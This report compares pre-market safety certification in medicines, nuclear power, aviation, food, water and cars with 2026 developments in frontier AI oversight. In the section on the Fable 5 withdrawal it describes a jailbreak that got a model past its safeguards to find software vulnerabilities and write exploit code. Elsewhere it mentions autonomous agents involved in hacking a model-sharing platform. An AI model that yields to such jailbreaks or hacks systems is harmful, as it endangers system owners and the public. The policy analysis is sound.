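# Pre-market safety certification in nuclear power, food, water and transport, and its possible use for frontier AI

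## What pre-market certification is and the forms it takes

Pre-market safety certification requires someone to show that a product or facility is safe enough before it can be sold or switched on. Depending on the sector, this is done by a government agency, an independent laboratory or sometimes the manufacturer. Forms of it govern nuclear reactors, passenger aircraft, medicines, some food ingredients, drinking water pipes and cars. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that run on them. Many of these proposals borrow from the US system for approving medicines, which was introduced after a mass poisoning.

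### The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster and the 1938 Act

In 1937 sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. A few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Massengill sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats; the count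 in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) is 105.

Massengill had broken no law by skipping the tests. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and misbranded medicines, but according to the history office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a properly labelled drug that met the requirements of the standard reference books could be sold whether "safe or hazardous, effective or useless". The agency's only charge was a technical one, that "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this product contained no alcohol. If the label had said "solution", Ballentine notes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover the drug.

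The recall went well. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with their helpers they recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed. The missing amount, slightly less than six gallons, caused all the deaths. The basic case for checking products before sale is that when a small quantity can kill, even a recall that recovers 98 percent comes too late.

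A bill to replace the 1906 law had sat in Congress for five years before the disaster led to its passage. President Roosevelt signed it as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II* of the agency's official history. The FDA had two months to approve the application, reject it or ask for more data, and if it did nothing, the application was approved automatically. Congress reversed that default in 1962 by requiring FDA officials to make an affirmative decision. By then the agency had received some 13,000 applications, over 6,000 of them in the first nine years, according to the FDA's *Part III*.

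A regulator's approval is evidence only about the properties that the regulator assessed. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA assessed new drugs for safety but generally not for effectiveness. When it later reviewed the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective.

### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the general form of this arrangement approval regulation and defines it in two parts. The regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some later step, such as release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Either part can exist alone. A city that caps the number of taxis can refuse permission without requiring any tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report certain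 test results to the government, but this requirement gave no official the power to stop a release.

The two powers reinforce each other when combined. A regulator that relies on trial results has a reason to check how the firm ran the trial, and the firm has a reason to run it the way the regulator wants because it needs the regulator's decision. The veto also changes how much testing a firm does. Suppose a company would launch a drug once it was 80 percent confident of its safety, but the regulator requires 95 percent. The company must then pay for the trials that close the gap or abandon the drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of such a regime therefore comes from the experiments before the decision rather than the decision itself.

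There is also a slower effect, which comes from a firm's reputation with the regulator. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals. A good reputation can raise the chance of the next approval and shorten the wait. This reasoning comes largely from mathematical models, and an influential one from 2007 assumes that the regulator sees every experiment, which real regulators do not. Carpenter and Ezell defend the assumption as a fair simplification for medicines, but it is harder to say whether it would be fair for AI.

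Pre-market rules are usually combined with rules that apply after sale. A medicine goes through Phase I trials for basic toxicity and Phase II and III trials for safety and effectiveness before the regulator decides whether to approve it. Afterwards the regulator can demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Companies can more easily neglect the duties that come after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research, or 31 percent. The study is descriptive, and some of the trials may have needed more time, but the result fits the theory's prediction, because a firm no longer needs the research findings once its product is on sale.

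A veto over sale can also leave a gap before the decision, when a product may reach people without being sold. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative then being introduced in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, refused to approve it because Merrell's clinical evidence was thin. Her refusal kept the drug off the American market while it caused thousands of severe birth defects elsewhere. But Merrell had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients in the United States without the agency's knowledge. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country linked to the drug.

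### From licence to notification

Certification comes in several forms, and the main difference between them is how much a maker can do without anyone else's consent.

A licence is the strictest form. The regulator gives permission for a particular facility or activity and can withdraw it. Nuclear power is the clearest example. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that an operator needs a licence to build a plant, run it and dismantle it. If Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation revokes a licence, the plant stops operating until the operator has reduced the risk and the regulator has accepted a new safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use.

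Under type certification, the regulator approves a design once, and the maker may then sell every unit that matches it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft this way, issuing a type certificate for the design and a separate production certificate for manufacturing duplicates. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents this pair as one possible template for AI. The template fits AI imperfectly because copies of a model are exact, which would leave regulators little to check for a production certificate. Customers can also alter a model after delivery far more easily than an airline can alter a wing.

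In third-party certification, an accredited body that is neither the manufacturer nor the regulator tests the product. In the United States, for example, independent laboratories test water pipes and fittings against a published standard for the contaminants they release into drinking water. How strict this is in practice depends on whether a law or enough buyers require the certificate.

American car makers self-certify their vehicles by declaring that they meet the federal safety standards before putting them on sale. The government tests samples later and can order a recall.

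Notification requires even less. A company that ships food into the United States must tell the FDA in advance. The agency can then inspect the shipment, but the importer does not have to submit proof of safety or wait for approval.

In practice, a form can be stricter or laxer than this ranking suggests. The 1938 Act gave the agency a veto, but applications were approved automatically if the agency did not act in time, so for those applications the Act worked much like notification. A car maker that faces an expensive recall may test more rigorously than a licence holder whose regulator rarely refuses an application.

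Most sectors mix the forms. In the table below, the rows for reactors, aircraft, food and medicines draw mainly on Behrens and Özcan.

| Sector | Object of approval | Who decides | Evidence on file | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Each plant, at each stage of its life | National nuclear regulator | Safety analysis with accident frequencies, or a safety case | Inspections, updated analyses, licence renewal |
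| Aircraft | The design, then its manufacture | Aviation authority | Technical assessments, studies, safety cases | Audits, continuous safety reporting |
| Food | Some ingredients and some types of business; many plants only register | Food regulator | Safety data for ingredients; hazard control plans for plants | Inspections, private audits |
| Drinking water | Pipes, fittings and treatment chemicals | Accredited independent certifiers | Laboratory tests for contaminants | Factory inspections, repeat tests |
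| Road vehicles | US: nothing before sale; EU: the vehicle type | US: the manufacturer; EU: a national authority | Tests against vehicle safety standards | Spot checks, defect investigations, recalls |
| Medicines | A drug for a stated use | Medicines regulator | Animal studies and clinical trials | Side-effect reports, further trials, withdrawal |

### Who sets the acceptable risk

Behrens and Özcan, two researchers at the International Center for Future Generations, compared the regulation of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, each in several countries. In all four industries, public authorities define how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the developer has to prove that its product stays within the limit. Sometimes the limit is a number. For example, the FAA wants critical system failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators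 rely less on numbers and require operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Under both approaches, the same rule applies to every company of the same type in a jurisdiction.

Behrens and Özcan also explain why this job falls to governments. No calculation can settle how much risk a society should accept, because the answer depends on what the society gets in return. Medicines regulators weigh side effects against the benefit to patients. British officials judged the tolerable risk from nuclear plants against everyday dangers such as traffic collisions. A company can supply the estimates for this judgement, but it has an interest in the outcome, and most of the people who would bear the risk are not its customers.

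Behrens and Özcan found the roles reversed in AI. Companies chose their own risk thresholds (the levels of risk that a product must stay below) and their own ways of measuring them, and government institutes tested only the models that developers gave them access to. The resulting company policies were inconsistent. If a model could give people with basic scientific training real help towards a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic's policy called for halting both development and release. At a roughly comparable level, OpenAI's policy halted release but let development continue. This evidence runs to late 2024, and both the law and the company policies have changed since.

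The other half of the comparison, that mature industries share a system of pre-market certification, has held up better, but it doesn't show that certification made them safe. Behrens and Özcan themselves cite Boeing, which withheld critical information about flight-control software from regulators before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed over 300 people. Their sample also leaves out cars. American car makers must meet a government standard, but they don't have to prove to anyone that a car meets it before they sell it.

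### What there is to certify in AI

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections in its network. Developers adjust these numbers repeatedly during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while the rest have to guard them against theft. A failed drug poses little danger while it sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but an unreleased model is still a target for theft.

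Most people use AI models through products that combine them with other software, as ChatGPT did with OpenAI's GPT-4. Other companies build search engines and language-learning apps on the same kind of model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that many of the risks come from what a particular product does in a particular setting and have little to do with the underlying model's abilities.

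A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. One type, the uplift study, compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. The company gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes this arrangement as a collaboration with the US government.

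Whether a regulator certifies models or products can affect what gets approved. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still share one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted product. A regulator who certified models would make a single decision covering both, while one who certified products would make two and might reasonably approve one and reject the other.

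Developers also use models internally before selling them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that during prerelease testing the models had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A rule that applies only at the point of sale would not cover this use, much as the FDA's veto did not cover Merrell's 20,000 patients. Some proposals therefore move the checkpoint earlier, to the training run. Under the sequence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), developers would at first only notify the government of a planned run. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for permission, as rocket operators already do before a launch.

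## What frontier AI developers must do before release today

As of December 2026, a developer in the United States does not need permission to release a frontier model. The main federal programme for examining new models is voluntary. California and the European Union require developers to assess risks, reduce them and disclose the results, but developers do not have to wait for an official to accept that work. However, in June 2026 the US government used an export law to make one company withdraw two models, and another company held a third back from the public at its request.

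### Executive Order 14409

Federal testing of AI models has rested on agreements with individual companies. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. In May 2026 the department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

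President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Since the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

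The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Public release may come later. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days of access before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow their products.

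The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something dangerous. It contains no pass mark, no duty to fix problems and no power to extend the 30 days. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government can test models but cannot veto their release. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

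Legal commentators criticised the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it created the basis for a workable regime but did not make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process. These complaints are compatible, because a statute could make the review compulsory and also limit what officials may do with the results.

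The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but they can still use powers they already have, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days after the signing.

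### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

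The cause was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this one led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, maintained that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these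 tests itself, but they are relevant because a jailbreak adds little risk if it only unlocks what attackers can get elsewhere. The government's case is harder to assess because the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, and Anthropic says the letter itself gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic also said in its statement that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. But the tests did not lead to a decision that the company could rely on. A medicines regulator can also withdraw a product it has approved, but the manufacturer at least gets a decision first and knows what standard the product met.

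### An export law applied to a hosted model

The department most likely acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that this law lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need. The "deemed exports" rule also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Together, these powers might explain how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in California.

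It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and they were poorly suited to the purpose. A model's weights are the clearest candidate for a controlled technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use.

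The government could argue instead that the exports were the model's answers, since some of them might contain technical information useful for a cyberattack. This argument has two problems, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's executive power blog. First, the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled outputs. Second, a user has at most potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the department's own position has been that potential access does not count as a release. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters did not work.

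The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. In the same letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

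By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. In a letter that DW describes, Lutnick attributed the lifting of the controls to commitments by the company, including proactive work on security. Anthropic also published its own list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research. Much of this resembles what a regulator would require of an applicant, but Anthropic agreed to it while two of its products were off the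 market.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI not to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

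OpenAI agreed and gave the model first to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave a milder account, saying the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI expected a general release within weeks. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because, it said, the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

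OpenAI's own standards did not require it to withhold the model. Its safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities, and OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The government was more cautious than OpenAI, and its view prevailed for a few weeks, although it had not published a threshold or a test result as OpenAI had.

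### An unpublished framework and a moral commitment

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On 4 August White House officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to end the confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. It may have done so for the companies that attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish the document, and smaller AI companies complained. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it.

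There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since a published set of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. That argument does not apply to the rules about who takes part and who decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on two such rules. The NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although trusted partners get early access to the most capable models.

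At the end of September the administration added a second voluntary agreement, after a series of AI security incidents that included a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involving OpenAI's autonomous agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a roundtable with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review reports on these controls. The president called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

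Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open. For certification, the main open question is what happens when a model does badly in an assessment. The company's board would receive the report, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, but they would mostly act after someone had done harm.

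### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system", and the events of June support that description. The order to Anthropic was legally a licence requirement for two named products. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls it the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, applied with even less process than the voluntary framework. With GPT-5.6, officials had a say in which customers could use an unreleased product. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models. Drug companies cooperate with the FDA partly because they will need its approval again, and AI developers now have a similar reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

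There is also considerable evidence on the other side. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. Fable 5 was already on sale when the letter arrived, so the government's action was closer to a recall than to a refused application. The government also did not apply the requirement generally, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

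Calling this "licensing" therefore overstates it. Someone who applies for a licence can find out what standard to meet, and the public can assume that every licensed product has passed the same examination. Neither was true in June. The government could test models if their developers agreed, and it could block at least some models under an export law whose reach was uncertain, but no rule connected the test results to the decision to block. Approval regulation depends on that connection. Without it, a company can't secure approval to release a model by testing it more thoroughly, and the government may never contact a company that tests very little.

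### Binding duties in California, New York and the European Union

States have imposed more duties on developers than Congress has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks before or when they release a new frontier model.

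The act does not let any official stop a release, but it does make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's published framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model and the company releases one anyway, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the top category, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. A company can also reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

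New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing, the governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. The announced penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the stricter June version would have left developers to judge the risk first, though the attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court.

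Congress could also override state laws of this kind. Its attempts to do so had not succeeded by the end of September, according to Duball.

The European Union's AI Act is broader and carries heavier penalties. It has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The act classes some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", based mainly on computing power. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to notify the European Commission of them, evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before putting these models on the market.

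The act lets the Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act provides a specific legal basis and a procedure for removing a model, both of which the American order of 12 June lacked. But these powers apply to models already on the market, so people may have been using a dangerous model for some time before the Commission acts.

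The act does require an assessment before sale for AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. In most cases the provider does this assessment itself and declares that the system conforms, much as American car makers do. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The high-risk category depends on what a system is for, so it would not cover a general-purpose model merely because the model was good at hacking.

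### Proposals for a legal power to refuse release

Several proposals in Washington would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would mandate evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would outline security testing for frontier models. Compulsory testing would cover developers who decline to volunteer, but it would not in itself settle who can refuse a release, or on what grounds.

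Anthropic has asked for a power of that kind. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that a third-party assessment had found to pose unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the letter, the company repeated that it supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. A large developer could benefit from such a law because it can afford the assessments more easily than its smaller rivals. But the proposal would also have let the government block Anthropic's own models, and Rozenshtein, who has no such stake, also concluded that Congress would need to set standards and define a process if the government meant to switch models on and off.

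The Federation of American Scientists has a more detailed design for the assessment stage, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess developers' models before government agencies make a decision. These centres have secure facilities and experience with military AI projects. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud computing services for its own use. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra stage would take time and money, and the framework would still be voluntary, but the same assessors could serve a compulsory scheme.

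Federal legislation looked unlikely in the autumn. President Trump opposed it, and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the principles in an earlier House task force report obsolete.

A law would also need to define failure, and the Fable 5 dispute showed how hard that is. Anthropic expects people to find some jailbreaks for any model, and argued that no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal scores how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on added ability,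 since weaker models could do the same work. The scale would let a company and a regulator argue about the same quantities, but the draft does not yet set a score at which a developer must keep a model off the market.

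## Nuclear reactors: licensing against a calculated level of risk

Nuclear regulators have also struggled to set a pass mark. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but gives no figure, and Congress left the decision about what that means to the regulator, which has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since the mid-1970s. For two decades officials made that decision without calculating the chance of an accident. Engineers picked a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and showed that the plant could withstand it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a water-cooled reactor until 1975.

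Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people to estimate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. It has strongly influenced reactor design, but it plays a smaller part than one might expect in deciding whether a particular plant gets a licence.

### From application to operation

A company that wants to build a reactor files a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its site, lists the accidents the plant must withstand, and gives calculations showing that it would. Much of the report concerns the barriers that contain radioactive material. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists three in an ordinary water-cooled reactor: the sealed metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel with its cooling pipes, and a containment building of reinforced concrete and steel. The applicant must explain what would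 keep these barriers intact if the electricity or cooling water failed.

NRC staff confirm that the application is complete, then check it against a standard review plan. They send the company questions and write their own evaluation of the answers. They also assess how routine operation and accidents would affect people living nearby. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reports to the commissioners, not the staff, gives a separate opinion. Opponents of the plant can contest the evidence at a hearing. If the NRC issues a licence, it attaches conditions on equipment, procedures and testing, and its inspectors enforce them for as long as the plant runs.

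Under the oldest rules, Part 50 of the agency's regulations, a company must apply twice, first for a permit to build and then for a licence to operate. It can therefore spend billions on a plant and still fail to get permission to run it. Part 52 makes the main decision earlier, by letting the company obtain a combined licence before it builds. The company must then pass inspections and tests against criteria set in the licence. A designer can also have a standard design certified before it has a site or a customer. NuScale was the first company to have a small modular reactor design certified, but anyone who wants to build one still needs a licence for the site.

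Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026, is an optional third licensing route alongside Parts 50 and 52. The design criteria in the older rules were written for water-cooled reactors and are poorly suited to reactors cooled by gas or molten salt. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, Part 53 instead sets safety objectives that apply to any technology. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that risk assessment mostly supplements other evidence under Parts 50 and 52, but is central under Part 53 to deciding which equipment is critical for safety and how to plan for emergencies and attacks. In a press release, the NRC (2026) promised that licensing would become "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while safety remained a priority.

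### The 1986 safety goals as yearly probabilities

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The advisory committee drafted a first set of numerical goals in 1980. The commissioners tried out a revised version for two years from 1983 and adopted the final one in August 1986.

The 1986 policy has two aims. People living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve this:

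- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

To turn a percentage into a probability, one needs the background risk. Industry guidance for new reactor types, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, puts the two objectives at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Those figures imply that about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and 1 in 500 dies of cancer:

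0.001 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 2,000,000 a year (prompt death)

0.001 × 1/500 = 1 in 500,000 a year (fatal cancer)

Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, so the number of people living near a plant doesn't affect whether it meets them. The advisory committee pointed this out in 1985. A plant exactly at the cancer objective would be expected to cause two deaths a year if a million people lived within ten miles, and one every 500 years if a thousand did, but it would meet the objective in both cases. The committee's 1980 draft had also limited the total number of deaths and given extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Neither became a numerical objective in the final policy.

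A neighbour's risk of death is hard for a reactor designer to use because it depends on the wind, the evacuation and the local population as well as the plant. So the NRC uses two simpler figures. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation (10⁻⁴ a year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year). A plant that meets the first figure will also meet the second if its containment building fails in no more than one core damage accident in ten, as the advisory committee recommended.

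The link from a release to the neighbours is looser. NRC staff looked at existing risk assessments and judged that 10⁻⁵ was low enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths. One can check what that judgement requires by dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁵, which gives 0.05. As long as a large early release would kill the average person within a mile with a probability below 1 in 20, a plant that meets the release figure also meets the health objective. The core damage figure seems to be stricter still. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, warned the commissioners that making it a fundamental goal could demand more of most plants than the health objectives did. (William Travers was then the head of the NRC's staff.)

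Even at 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would average about one core damage accident a century.

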